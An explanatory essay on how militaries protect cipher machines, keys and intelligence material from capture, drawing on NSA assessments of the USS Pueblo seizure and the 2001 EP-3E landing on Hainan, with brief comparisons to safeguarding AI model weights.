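# Protecting sensitive equipment from capture: emergency destruction, zeroization and anti-tamper hardware

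## What can a captor learn from a captured machine, and what can prevent it?

Armed forces and intelligence services take secret equipment to places where they may lose it. They carry cipher machines in jeeps and helicopters, operate listening gear on ships along foreign coasts, and keep both in embassies in cities that can turn hostile within a day. North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the USS Pueblo, in 1968, and in 2001 a US Navy EP-3E reconnaissance aircraft had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan with its crew and electronics aboard. The crew usually responds with emergency destruction, which means destroying, jettisoning or erasing the secret material in the minutes before capture. Engineers have also built devices that erase themselves when somebody opens them, and the US Defense Department has a program, called anti-tamper, for putting such protection into its weapons.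 AI companies now face a similar problem. A trained AI model is a large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them from a server and has suitable hardware can run the model.

The captor is whoever holds the equipment after its loss, and has time, laboratories and possibly the crew to draw on. Such losses are routine in wartime. In about 1981, David Boak lectured to staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In the lectures, which the US Department of Defense has since released, he put Vietnam losses of the NESTOR voice-encryption device at 1,001, from an inventory of more than 30,000. Most went down with aircraft or were captured when ground units were overrun.

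### Keys, data, design and use

A cipher machine scrambles a message using a key, a short secret number, and a station with the same machine and key can unscramble it. A captor who finds the current key can read current traffic and any earlier messages in that key that their listening stations have recorded. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs recounts in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) how a Spaniard stole the cipher of Napoleon's commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

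Stored data is everything the machine or its crew has collected or brought along, including recorded signals, reports, orders and manuals. Its loss can do harm even when the individual documents are unremarkable. According to NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, General Marshall Carter, the agency's director when the Pueblo was lost, told Congress that the great danger was that the Soviet Union and China could learn about American success against their communications and then improve their security.

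The design, in hardware or software, is harder to value, but NSA's spending to learn about Soviet designs gives some idea. According to Boak's US Department of Defense lectures, NSA was spending tens of millions of dollars and tens of thousands of working hours to find out how the Soviet Union protected its communications, because an attack on a cipher is unlikely to succeed until the attacker knows how the cipher works. A captured machine can supply much of that knowledge at once. It may also help the captor guess what the owner will build next and copy the engineering.

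Sometimes a captor can use the captured equipment itself. Boak recalled "the large number of tactical US radios" that became the backbone of North Vietnamese and Viet Cong radio networks. A captured device that identifies aircraft as friendly is more dangerous, but its value doesn't last, because an enemy can pass as a friend only by obtaining the device's secret before the owner stops using it.

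A captor gains most by capturing both the machine and its keys. Boak noted that someone who has obtained the keys may be able to defeat a cipher with no known weakness, but may also need the machine to do it. Destroying either one is therefore useful, even if the other is captured.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs wrote at a time when the French army used a codebook, in effect a secret dictionary. He set out six requirements for a military cipher, two of which are relevant to capture. The system must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. The correspondents must also be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they wish. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version, which is that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and its designers should assume everything else is public.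 The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system".

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of tables, codebooks and mechanical devices. He argued that if many officers hold a codebook, the army risks the whole system whenever any of them goes into battle, so in practice it will give ciphers only to a few senior commanders. The army could issue a cipher to everybody if the cipher stayed secure after its equipment was lost.

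Petitcolas generalizes from these two requirements that every secret in a security system is a place where the system may break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. A key is a *replaceable secret*. Once its owner has issued a new key to all users, a step called supersession, the old key cannot decrypt messages sent afterward. A radar design, a code-breaking program and the weights of an AI model are *irreplaceable secrets*, because their owner can build something newer but cannot make the captor's copy stop working.

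American practice in the 1960s followed the principle closely. After the Pueblo's capture, NSA told the Pentagon's research office that it expected to lose tactical cipher machines occasionally. Keys that lasted no more than 24 hours protected the traffic, so NSA saw no need for an emergency hardware change, "even though the loss of the technology involved was greatly regretted".

That regret points to one limit of Kerckhoffs's principle. Another is that a new key has to reach every user, including those who are cut off. Kerckhoffs himself considered the freedom to change keys essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through the accidents of a long campaign. NSA at first limited each NESTOR network to about 250 holders of a common key because capture was likely, then allowed 400, and finally accepted a country-wide network for aircraft that might turn up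 anywhere. Each change made the system easier to use but also made a captured key more valuable.

Changing a key protects only later messages, not those already transmitted. A US Army course text, *Emergency Destruction*, ranks cryptographic material in nine classes. Superseded and current keys come first, while classified parts of the machines come seventh. Superseded keys presumably rank so high because an enemy may have recorded months of messages that those keys could decrypt.

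The design also deserves more protection than a strict reading of Kerckhoffs would suggest. In the US Department of Defense lectures, Boak answered colleagues who wanted to stop classifying cipher machines because NSA already assumed they would be lost. He argued that the loss might happen late or not at all, and that a machine held by one or two countries is still unknown to some 160 others. NSA also could not prove that most of its ciphers were unbreakable; it had only failed to break them itself. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, because Boak wanted secrecy to delay an adversary and did not rely on it to keep the traffic secure.

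Boak complained that because NSA had told people since 1950 that the key was what mattered, every proposal to protect the hardware looked like "a solution looking for a problem". One such project put tiny explosive charges on circuit boards to destroy critical junctions on command. The demonstration models worked, but NSA took the project no further, partly because of cost.

### The defences, from before the loss to after it

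The easiest defence is to carry less. The Army course text *Emergency Measures* says a commander can evacuate material, store it securely or destroy it, and advises cutting holdings to a minimum as soon as an emergency looks imminent. In 1969, for the same reason, NSA began reviewing the documents aboard ships and other mobile platforms. A related policy is to send only old, less sensitive machines to dangerous posts. Boak thought this clearly inadequate, because it left people under attack without good secure equipment when they most needed to report.

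Physical destruction comes next, with axes, sledgehammers, shredders, incinerators and thermite, and it is harder than it sounds. Boak's US Department of Defense lectures describe a helicopter that burned to little more than slag in Vietnam, but whose NESTOR ran perfectly after someone recovered and cleaned it. A smashed machine may stop working but still leave enough for a laboratory to reconstruct the circuits. Small chips can pass through a disintegrator whole. Some shredders and disintegrators needed outside power, which failed or was cut during attacks on embassies. A fire in a closed vault could kill the people who lit it.

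Captors can also reconstruct shredded paper documents, as Iranians did after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The embassy's shredder was a model that NSA had rejected for its own use. NSA's standard allowed fragments no larger than 1.2 by 13 millimetres, or a slightly longer and narrower strip, and its engineers had tested whether computer-assisted edge matching could reassemble pieces of that size.

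Throwing material overboard puts it out of reach if the water is deep and the crew can get to the rail. By 1981 NSA had grown sceptical of this method because submersibles could reach greater depths. The agency had also discovered that some of its electronic cipher machines float.

Zeroization means erasing keys or other secret data from a device's memory so that nobody can recover them. It can take seconds and requires no physical destruction, but some memories keep traces after erasure, and it does not protect the hardware design. Zeroization works best on small secrets, so it helps to keep all stored data encrypted. The crew then has to destroy only the key to make a disk full of files unreadable, a method called cryptographic erasure. This fails if another copy of the key survives, or if the captor takes the machine while it is running and the key is still in memory.

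All of these measures need somebody, or something, to act in time. Protective hardware is meant to work after the crew has gone. Weingart, in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), separates three kinds:

| Kind | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant | Makes the device hard to open | A bank vault |
| Tamper-responsive | Detects the opening, then erases or disables the device | A burglar alarm |
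| Tamper-evident | Shows afterwards that somebody opened the device | A seal on a medicine bottle |

Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response are not equally useful against a captor. The owner learns nothing new from a broken seal on a machine that is already in a foreign laboratory. A seal helps when equipment comes back, or when a thief has had an hour alone with it, and then only if somebody inspects the seal. Tamper resistance delays the captor, who usually has plenty of time. Only tamper response removes the secret, and it has to work without outside help.

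The record of such hardware gives reason for caution. Boak reported in 1981 that early attempts at automatic zeroization had been disappointing. Current AI chips come more than four decades after the devices he described, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) still found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

After equipment is lost, the owner can still replace the keys, and it is best to do so without waiting to be certain what the enemy obtained. Boak's colleagues often had a day or less to make a first estimate, and their first reactions were usually wrong, too optimistic about as often as too pessimistic. A proper assessment could take many months of interviews and laboratory work on the debris.

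### What favours the captor, and what favours the owner

The time a captor has affects which attacks are practical. Weingart describes people cutting through a protective casing with a knife and stopping just short of the sensor, and notes that dripping water will eventually get through many materials. X-rays can show where the parts are before anyone starts cutting. Cooling a common type of memory chip below freezing can preserve its contents for seconds to hours after the power goes off.

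Several specimens help a captor even more, because the captor can ruin one while learning how to open the next. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance* contrasts bank security modules with pay-television cards. A service engineer could disable a module's protection on one visit and extract the keys on another, but banks keep the module under observation and control such visits closely. Makers of pay-television cards can't do this, since an opponent can take home as many cards as they like and work on them unsupervised. A military captor is in much the same position as that opponent.

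Prisoners can also explain what the equipment was for and how its owners used it. American forces benefited from this in Vietnam, where some of them doubted for years that the enemy could intercept, understand and act on American voice radio. *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide*, a mailing-list post that quotes NSA's lectures, lists captured documents, interrogations, and the capture of an entire listening unit with its radios and operators as the evidence that finally ended these doubts.

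A captor may also fail to recognize the equipment or take no interest in it. NSA recovered some material after weeks or months in hostile hands and found no sign that anyone had known or cared what it was. The agency therefore guarded its damage assessments closely, since an enemy who read them would have learned what to look for.

The owner's main advantage is preparation. A US Navy Reserve instruction has separate enclosures for moving material to safety, for precautionary destruction, for complete destruction and for recording exercises. Luck also helped in Tehran, where the most successful burning took place at an Army communications center that stored incendiary devices for the whole area. The staff piled their cipher material in a shed, covered it with about 300 of the devices, lit the pile and left. The owner also decides beforehand how much is at risk by choosing how many secrets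 travel, how small they are and how quickly a new key can replace a lost one.

Three questions therefore apply to every case of capture: whether there was time to act between the first sign of danger and the loss of control, whether the method of destruction was adequate against later laboratory work on the remains, and whether the owner could change the secret afterwards. If the secret was a key, changing it quickly can make up for failed destruction, at least for later messages. If it was a design, a file of intercepts or a set of model weights, the captor keeps whatever the crew failed to destroy.

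## Why did the crew of the USS Pueblo destroy so little?

The USS Pueblo was a US Navy ship that intercepted radio and radar signals. It left Sasebo, Japan, on 10 January 1968 for its first patrol, along the east coast of North Korea. The officers who planned the voyage did not expect an attack. According to NSA's *The TRS Program Part II*, the USS Banner had followed the same route about a year earlier and had only been harassed. NSA had misgivings, and on 29 December 1967 it sent the Joint Chiefs of Staff a message about North Korean behaviour. *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley, 2015) found that reviewers at the agency had weakened a junior analyst's draft of the message, and that the final text did not contain the word "warning".

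Shortly before noon on 23 January, a North Korean submarine chaser approached the Pueblo in international waters, 15.8 miles from the nearest land. Three torpedo boats and two fighter aircraft followed half an hour later, according to the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association's *USS PUEBLO Assault*. North Korean gunfire wounded several of the crew, one fatally, before a boarding party took the ship. North Korea held the survivors for eleven months. Most of what NSA knew about the destruction effort came from what they remembered when American officers debriefed them in December 1968 and January 1969.

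### Time and tools

The crew lost time before the shooting started. Mobley reports NSA's view that qualified linguists would have understood that the patrol boats were manoeuvring to fire 20 minutes before the first shots. The two Korean linguists aboard were too rusty to follow fast radio talk. An order to prepare for emergency destruction came fairly early, according to NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo*, but the crew destroyed nothing until the North Koreans opened fire. Men in the Research room, which held the intercept equipment, then started emergency destruction five or six minutes before the bridge's order reached them.

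NSA estimated that this left the crew 20 to 40 minutes to destroy the intelligence documents. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo, AGER-2* gives 30 to 45 minutes for the cipher machines.

Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025), an extract from Jack Cheevers's book *Act of War*, recounts that the captain, Commander Lloyd Bucher, sought a rapid-destruction system both in Bremerton, on the American west coast, and in Japan. He did not get one, and NSA later faulted him for not pursuing the request and for not making sure his men knew what to do in an emergency. The crew had fire axes, sledgehammers, small hammers and chair legs to hand, according to NSA's *Cryptologic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo*. The ship also had two slow shredders, which nobody used.

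Lieutenant Steve Harris, who commanded the intelligence detachment, had never drilled his men in emergency destruction. He told his debriefers that during the attack, "I didn't pay any attention to the emergency destruction." He spent the attack supervising the radio circuit to the US naval station at Kami Seya, Japan, because he worried that somebody would transmit unauthorized information while senior officers were following events.

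### Ten cipher machines in a small room

The Pueblo carried ten cipher machines of four types in the cramped Crypto Room. The one KL-47 was an old electromechanical machine that enciphered messages before transmission. Two KW-7s encrypted teletype traffic as it went out. Three KWR-37s received the Navy's encrypted intelligence broadcast, and four KG-14s worked with them on other fleet broadcasts. The crew threw none of the ten machines overboard, though a few circuit boards went out through a porthole.

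Crewmen spent 15 to 20 minutes destroying the KL-47 and four sets of its rotors, the wired wheels that do the enciphering. They smashed the keyboard, printer and stepping mechanism with a sledgehammer and an axe, and broke the rotors so thoroughly that NSA thought it would be very hard to make a working set from the pieces. This was the best destruction work in the room, but much of the effort went into a machine whose capture mattered little. NSA thought the Soviet Union almost certainly knew the KL-47 already, since NATO countries held about 10,000 units of a functionally identical model. Destroying the rotors was more useful, because Soviet intelligence had recently tried to obtain rotors and key lists while showing no interest in the machine.

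The KW-7 was more valuable. The crew removed most of the circuit boards from one of the two machines, knocked the small modules off them and punched holes in the front panel with an axe, but left in place the two boards that contained the logic for generating and combining the key. The Crypto Museum counts this machine as properly destroyed, which seems too generous. They reached the other KW-7 only after the North Koreans had come aboard. Nobody could find a hammer, so the crew threw its boards against a wall. One crewman thought this machine could run again with a new programming plug.

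The crew piled the KWR-37 boards on the deck, but the room was too crowded to swing a sledgehammer properly. The men changed to smaller hammers, broke the tubes and knocked off components, but left the boards themselves mostly alone. They treated the KG-14 boards much the same way. Two of the four KG-14 cabinets had no damage.

The crew destroyed none of the spare parts. The kits for the KWR-37 and the KG-14 were under the operating position for the Kami Seya circuit, where an operator was still sending reports. NSA concluded that North Korea could very probably use the spares and surviving boards to assemble at least one working KW-7, one KWR-37 and one KG-14.

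Panic explains only part of this. NSA investigators later attacked similar machines with sledgehammers and fire axes, hitting them as hard and as often as the crew remembered doing. According to Station HYPO, the circuit boards largely withstood the pounding, and some smashed components could be reassembled in as little as thirty minutes. A calm crew with the same hammers would probably have done only a little better. NSA's cryptographic assessment praised "a very concentrated and noteworthy effort", given the time and tools available. Its assessment of the intelligence documents described "almost total confusion", but that assessment concerned a different room.

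### Paper under fire

The men in the Research room lit fires in two or three trash cans in the passageway. Smoke filled the area, so they moved the cans to the open deck, where the men were exposed to gunfire. Others packed documents into weighted bags to throw overboard. When the weighted bags ran out, they used laundry bags and mattress covers.

The crew threw only one bag overboard before they were ordered to stop, partly because of the gunfire and partly because the water was only 34 fathoms (about 62 metres) deep. The men believed that Navy rules required 100 fathoms. The concern about depth was reasonable, since North Korea claimed to have recovered the bag, and the CIA reported in August 1968 that North Korean divers had brought up jettisoned gear. But the captors would at least have had to search the seabed for papers, which would have taken time. Instead, the crew tore up some of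 the documents and emptied some of the bags onto the passageway floor, intending to burn the heap, but nobody lit it.

The destruction of the keys went no better. Most of them were in a safe near the officers' wardroom, and the ship's emergency plan assigned nobody to empty it. The custodian reached it about ten minutes after the order. Crewmen stationed nearby helped him, but they could not tell one kind of cipher material from another, and afterwards could describe what they had burned only in terms such as "two long gray paperback documents". The work at the safe lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and the men spent about ten of those burning material. Then North Korean gunfire wounded several of them, and the destruction nearly stopped.

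The North Koreans took about 30 more minutes to gain full control of the ship. The crew spent almost none of that time destroying the keys, though it was longer than the total time they had spent at the safe.

The crew could destroy material when the task was simple. When the order came, the men in the radio room tied the month's three code documents to a tool box and threw it overboard. These were the only cryptographic documents that NSA could positively identify as destroyed.

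### Too much aboard

The hammers and trash cans might have sufficed for a smaller load. Before the Pueblo sailed, the US naval command in Japan ordered it to leave various cipher systems ashore because the mission was risky. The crew left behind the keys and operating instructions for the ship's four KG-14s, but the same command told them to keep the machines and their repair kits aboard. Four of the ship's ten cipher machines were therefore unusable on the voyage but could still be captured. The KG-14 was also a relatively new design that the United States had shared only with Britain, Canada and Australia, and NSA knew of no earlier loss.

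The old keys were still aboard because a postal delivery failed and the custodian did not follow the rules. The Navy had sent the ship a list authorizing the destruction of its November and December 1967 keys, but the Post Office returned it undelivered. Navy rules required the custodian to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month even without a list, so the last of them should have been destroyed eight days before the capture.

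The ship carried even more intelligence documents. NSA counted about 397 separate documents on signals intelligence, only 55 of which concerned North Korea. Several offices had supplied the ship independently, so it carried duplicates. It also kept a copy of everything it had received over the Navy's intelligence broadcast from 5 to 23 January, roughly 8,000 messages according to Mobley. About 3,500 of these messages concerned North Vietnam and were of no use to a ship off Korea.

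Because the Pueblo was the crew's home base, it also held their personnel records and classified study materials. At least eight technicians had brought personal notebooks full of classified details from earlier postings to help with their work and promotion exams. NSA thought the notebooks were probably the most damaging of the items not on any inventory. The crew began tearing them up but stopped to deal with the broadcast rolls.

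NSA concluded that the damage to American cryptography would have been negligible if the ship had carried only authorized material and the crew had practised destroying it. That is plausible for the keys but less convincing for the intelligence documents, because most of the harmful material in them had been properly issued.

The Navy struggled to assign blame. Its Court of Inquiry recommended courts-martial for Bucher and Harris, and the commander of the Pacific Fleet reduced this to letters of reprimand. NSA's history records that Secretary of the Navy John Chafee then dropped all the charges. He said that every level of command had relied on the freedom of the high seas, and that the consequences should not fall on one or two people.

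### What the famous totals count

Popular accounts of the Pueblo often repeat three numbers that come from different counts: 539 items aboard, up to 80 percent of them compromised, and only 5 percent of the electronic gear destroyed beyond repair.

The figure of 539 is from Cheevers, who credits it to an NSA assessment and describes it as the number of classified documents and pieces of equipment on the ship. He applies the 80 percent to that whole total. NSA's summary report gives no such total, and its percentage covers only documents. It estimated that North Korea held 50 to 80 percent of the classified documents known to be aboard. The 80 percent is the pessimistic end of that range, which is wide because nobody knew how much of the torn paper the captors could piece together.

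The Navy had its own estimate of 80 percent, which one of its officers gave the new Deputy Secretary of Defense in February 1969 as "my quick and dirty assessment" of the documents and other information lost. The deputy secretary and his superior replied that damage assessment was NSA's job.

The 5 percent refers to the intercept equipment: the receivers, recorders and displays in the Research room. Most of these were unclassified individually, but the way they fitted together revealed what the United States was listening for. The men had hit the front panels, which jammed the equipment in its racks and protected the insides from further blows. Mobley writes that perhaps 95 percent of the "cryptologic equipment" survived, which a reader could easily take to mean the cipher machines, but NSA gave no percentage for those.

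| Material | What NSA concluded |
|---|---|
| Intelligence documents | 50 to 80 percent in North Korean hands |
| Intercept equipment | About 5 percent destroyed beyond repair |
| Cipher machines | Design of all four types compromised; a working example of three types very probable |
| Maintenance manuals for the cipher machines | About half of the seven torn up, none burned; all presumed captured |
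| Keys | All presumed captured; 2 of 36 books of key cards identified as destroyed |

The presumption that every key was lost rests on policy as much as evidence. The crew certainly burned some keys, but they could not tell which, so NSA had to treat them all as lost.

### Old keys and new keys

On 24 January, the day after the capture, American authorities ordered every holder of the KW-7, KL-47 and KW-37 keys that the Pueblo carried to stop using them immediately. (The KWR-37 receivers were part of the KW-37 broadcast system.) Users of some minor tactical codes had to keep using them sparingly until replacements arrived. By 1 March new material had replaced the remaining reserve keys. The captured main-system keys therefore could not be used to read future messages, and NSA saw no sign that anyone had exploited the minor codes in the meantime.

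Losing the keys for the January intelligence broadcast hardly mattered, because the decrypted messages were on the ship anyway. The keys for November and December 1967 exposed much more. Everyone on a network uses the same key list or set of key cards, so one ship's copy could be used to decrypt the traffic of all the other holders. Three of the captured KW-7 lists had 600 copies each. NSA estimated that the old keys covered about 117,000 messages, not counting those on the KW-7 networks, for which it had no figures.

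North Korea could not have made much use of the captured keys by itself, because it had no means of intercepting and storing American traffic on the scale required. The Soviet Union had the means, and it could read two months of past messages if it obtained the keys and had recorded the traffic with accurate timing.

In January 1968 officials assumed that the custodian had destroyed the old keys on schedule, so nobody reviewed the November and December traffic to see what an enemy might learn from it. NSA discovered the mistake only when the crew came home nearly a year later. By then, according to NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969), much of the broadcast material no longer existed, and the damage could not be evaluated.

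### What the prisoners added

The captors had the machines, the manuals and the men who repaired them, and they used each to check the others. NSA describes a North Korean "electronics expert" who questioned the technicians intensively. One technician at first drew simplified diagrams of the KW-7 that contained mistakes, which his interrogators did not notice. In later sessions the expert pointed out the mistakes and demanded better drawings. When the technician pleaded a poor memory, the expert produced the diagrams from a captured manual and asked him to explain the symbols. When another technician began explaining basic theory, the expert would say he already knew it. Captured service records also showed the interrogators what each man had trained on.

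NSA distinguished between what the operators and the maintenance technicians revealed. The operators could explain little beyond the operating instructions. The technicians' explanations saved the North Koreans an estimated three to six months of analysis, although NSA thought a laboratory could eventually have worked out everything they revealed. The North Koreans learned much less about machines that were not aboard. They had a list of other American equipment and asked about it repeatedly, but most of the men had never worked closely with it and could offer only crude sketches.

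The North Koreans publicized many of the captured intelligence papers but none of the cipher material. NSA took this as a sign that they understood the cipher material's importance and did not want the United States to know how much of it they had.

The loss of the intelligence documents did the broadest damage. NSA feared that the countries whose communications the documents described might spend the next ten years changing their methods. DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)* reports that North Korea changed its communications security afterwards. NSA had warned that tracing any particular change to the Pueblo would be extremely difficult, since most countries revise their procedures all the time.

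### The machines and John Walker's keys

NSA's summary report rated the threat to American communications from the loss of the cipher machines as "zero to minimal". This reasoning follows Kerckhoffs's principle. NSA had also designed the KW-7 for use near the front, where it expected to lose some. Eight had already gone missing in Southeast Asia, and NSA presumed that four of those were compromised. All the NATO countries had received the KW-7's design or were about to.

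A later evaluation, which DVIDS quotes, called the probable compromise of the machines' logic "a major intelligence coup without parallel in modern history". It said that losses of specific messages had probably been small, and that the greater concern was what the captors could learn from American technology and build into their own ciphers. Louis Tordella, NSA's deputy director, shared that concern and thought the main long-run loss would be in American intelligence, because other countries' messages would become harder to read.

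NSA acknowledged that the reassurance about American messages depended on the enemy not obtaining keys. In its cryptographic assessment, it judged that the enemy was unlikely to obtain them, but noted that the captured publications described how the Navy distributed its keys and would help anyone trying to steal them. Tordella wrote in July 1969 that knowledge of American practice would "greatly facilitate exploitation of key acquired from clandestine procurement" if the enemy could identify the circuit and had recorded its traffic.

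John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling such keys to the Soviet Union in 1967, before the Pueblo sailed. He continued, with the help of a small ring of relatives and a Navy friend, until his arrest in 1985. Mobley points out that the officials who assessed the damage in 1969 did not know about Walker, so they could not consider that the Soviet Union might combine his keys with the captured machines.

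Walker's sales and the capture of the machines are well established, but Soviet access to the machines is less certain. NSA wrote in 1969 that it had no firm evidence that North Korea had passed the captured papers to another communist power, though it thought this reasonable to assume. Cheevers, relying on NSA sources, writes that Soviet technicians examined material from the ship "immediately after the seizure" and that several electronic components went to the Soviet Union for study.

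The last step, in which Soviet analysts used Walker's keys in machines rebuilt from the Pueblo's to read American traffic, is an inference. Mobley describes only the potential for this. The inference is reasonable, since stolen keys are of little use to someone who does not know how the machine works. But the Soviet Union might have learned the KW-7's design without North Korea's help, because the machine was in use across NATO and several had been lost in Southeast Asia. NSA thought that having the KG-14 would save the Soviet Union years of work, so the Pueblo's capture could have made a bigger difference with that machine, but only if Walker also supplied KG-14 key cards.

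Mobley attributes the planning of the seizure to Pyongyang and suggests North Korean motives, including rivalry with South Korea and competition among the North's generals. It is also possible that Moscow encouraged the seizure to obtain machines to match its new supply of keys, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

NSA's technical claim still holds, but its judgment that an enemy was unlikely to obtain the keys was wrong when NSA wrote it. Changing the keys was the right response to the capture of a single set. It did not protect against an insider, who could sell the replacement keys as well.

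## What did the crew of the EP-3E save and lose on Hainan?

On the morning of 1 April 2001, a Chinese F-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea with a US Navy EP-3E, a propeller aircraft that intercepted radio and radar signals. The fighter crashed and its pilot died. The American pilot landed his damaged aircraft at Lingshui, a Chinese military airfield on Hainan, after the control tower failed to answer his calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and still had the aircraft in late June. China blamed the Americans for the collision, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), it happened in international airspace about 70 miles from the island, apparently because the Chinese pilot misjudged a close pass.

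Most public knowledge of the destruction effort comes from a classified assessment that the U.S. Navy and NSA completed in July 2001. Journalists saw a redacted report two years after the collision. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the full text in 2013. The Intercept made it public in 2017 in *Burn After Reading*, which also draws on interviews with the pilot and another crew member.

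The investigators debriefed the crew twice, searched the returned aircraft and re-enacted part of the destruction in a laboratory. They promised the crew confidentiality to encourage them to speak openly. The second debriefing came more than 30 days after the first, and by then the crew's accounts had become less accurate.

### From collision to surrender

The official American times are in Coordinated Universal Time, eight hours behind local time on Hainan.

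| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0105 | The fighter hits the EP-3E's left outboard propeller |
| 0113 | The crew sends a Mayday call by secure satellite radio |
| 0134 | The EP-3E lands at Lingshui |
| 0141 | The crew reports its landing by satellite radio |
| About 0200 | The pilot orders the crew off the aircraft |

The collision rolled the EP-3E almost upside down, and it fell about 14,000 feet before the pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, fully regained control. During the dive he ordered the crew to prepare to bail out. Once he had partial control, he told them to prepare to ditch in the sea and to begin emergency destruction. He then decided the aircraft probably wouldn't survive ditching and flew to the nearest airfield.

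Some military critics thought Osborn should have ditched the plane at sea or tried to reach Vietnam, about 180 miles away. Either alternative might have kept the equipment from China, but would have put the 24 crew members at much greater risk. Osborn told The Intercept that ditching "would have killed us all". The investigators praised his flying and did not fault the landing.

The crew therefore had 29 minutes in the air after the collision and about 26 more on the ground before they left the aircraft. According to the Chinese times in the Congressional Research Service report, they had 26 minutes in the air. The Intercept gives about 40, which matches neither set of times. The crew member it interviewed estimated that about 20 minutes were left for destruction. That estimate seems about right, because the U.S. Navy and NSA found that destruction began several minutes after the collision.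 The crew of the Pueblo had a similar amount of time, but they were under gunfire.

### The cipher devices and their keys

The crew threw about 95 percent of the keys and codebooks into the sea. The navigator collected most of the cipher material in a locking metal box, which the crew eventually threw out of a hatch over the right wing. They also threw out three of the four fill devices, small hand-held units that load keys into cipher machines. The U.S. Navy and NSA thought China was very unlikely to find the items because they were small and scattered along the aircraft's path.

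Sixteen cipher devices stayed aboard, most of them for secure voice radio. The crew zeroized them all, which overwrote their key memories several times with ones and zeros. The investigators called this "100 percent effective", a strong claim given that some memories keep traces after erasure. Whether the erasure was complete mattered little once NSA had replaced the keys.

The crew did not smash the sixteen devices, but this did the United States little harm because every model left aboard had already been compromised, though not directly to China. Parts of one model had appeared on Internet auction sites. Unlike the Pueblo, the aircraft also carried no maintenance manuals for the cipher devices.

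Sixteen sets of keys and codebook pages also stayed aboard. The crew tore the paper by hand and scattered the pieces around the cabin. American experts later showed that they could reassemble key tape torn this way. When the aircraft came back, some pieces were missing, and the investigators concluded that China had kept them.

Within 15 hours of the landing, NSA had made sure that every captured key except one was replaced. Its staff contacted colleagues in Okinawa, where the flight had started, to find out what the aircraft had carried, but a poor inventory made this harder. The same day, they messaged the managers of the affected networks to tell them to change their keys, and sent new ones by radio where possible.

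Most of the captured keys were for 31 March and 1 April, so China could still have read some Pacific traffic from those two days if it had recorded the messages and reassembled the torn tape. NSA asked the network managers what they had transmitted. Those days fell on a weekend, and the exposed traffic was a few low-level reports that would soon have lost their value. Nobody had made such a check for the Pueblo's old keys until it was too late.

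The aircraft carried more key material than it needed, including nearly a month's worth that would not take effect until well after the flight. The squadron owned electronic key loaders, which can hold many keys and are easy to zeroize, but had not put one on this aircraft. If the keys had been in a loader and the paper tape left at base, the crew would have had no tape to tear up.

### The GPS key

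The exception was the worldwide key for the Global Positioning System (GPS), which military users relied on to authenticate the system's data. A captor with the key might have been able to mislead those users with false signals.

This key had about 250,000 users, some of them in partner countries. US Space Command, which controlled the key, had never replaced it worldwide before and did not finish until 12 April, 11 days after the landing. The US Navy and NSA noted no anomalies in the meantime.

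Space Command might have taken longer if it had not recently learned, during operations in Europe, to give users the next editions of the key in advance.

### Computers, tapes and paper

The crew did much worse with the intelligence material. They had brought aboard six portable computers, three for intercepted communications and three for radar signals.

| Computer | What the crew did | What the investigators concluded |
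|---|---|---|
| Rugged portable computer with a signal processor | Threw it to the deck | All data compromised |
| Laptop with signal-analysis software | Stowed it in the galley | All data compromised |
| Communications supervisor's laptop | Hit it with the fire axe | Data recovery very unlikely, but possible |
| Radar evaluator's laptop | Hit it with the fire axe and left it aboard | Drive probably survived; all data compromised |
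| Two other radar laptops | Hit them with the fire axe and threw them out | Recovery from the sea very unlikely |

The rugged computer and the analysis laptop were the most damaging losses. The laptop held the source code of its programs, along with tutorials and sample signals, so a captor could learn to modify the tools as well as run them. The mission did not require the source code or so many tools. The rugged computer came back without two special circuit boards it needed for its work.

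Neither the crew nor the ground staff knew everything that was on the computers. Some files had come with standard software packages, and others were left over from earlier missions. People had loaded some of the files without realizing it. Deleted files had probably left recoverable fragments too. The written inventory listed computers and disks but not all the files on them, and investigators learned of some classified papers only when they searched the returned aircraft.

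Most of the classified paper stayed aboard, either intact or torn by hand. It included technical notes, intelligence directives and study guides for trainees, who often worked on their qualifications during flights. The papers and software identified several dozen employees of NSA and a Navy intelligence unit. Travel orders and similar documents listed the home addresses and Social Security numbers of crew members and people who were not on the flight.

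The equipment built into the aircraft was less of a loss than its quantity suggests, because much of it was old or commercially available. Osborn told The Intercept that the aircraft had been two weeks away from a major upgrade. The crew erased the memories of the radar equipment but did not destroy the hardware, and the investigators assumed that China could study all of it.

### Why the destruction failed

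The aircraft had no shredder and no tools intended for destruction. Its fire axe was a dull hatchet about 16 inches long, meant for cutting a way out of the cabin. The crew used it vigorously but mostly without knowing where to hit. They attacked the displays and controls at their consoles, but the tuners and signal processors, which were tougher and harder to reach, survived.

A laptop poses the same problem, since the screen and keyboard are easy to break but the data is on a drive inside the case. The crew probably destroyed only one of the three drives in the radar laptops with the axe. The U.S. Navy and NSA recommended marking every drive to show where to strike it.

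One crew member took the metal box from the navigator and used it as a hammer. It burst open and scattered the keys, and others lost time gathering and repacking them before they could throw the box out.

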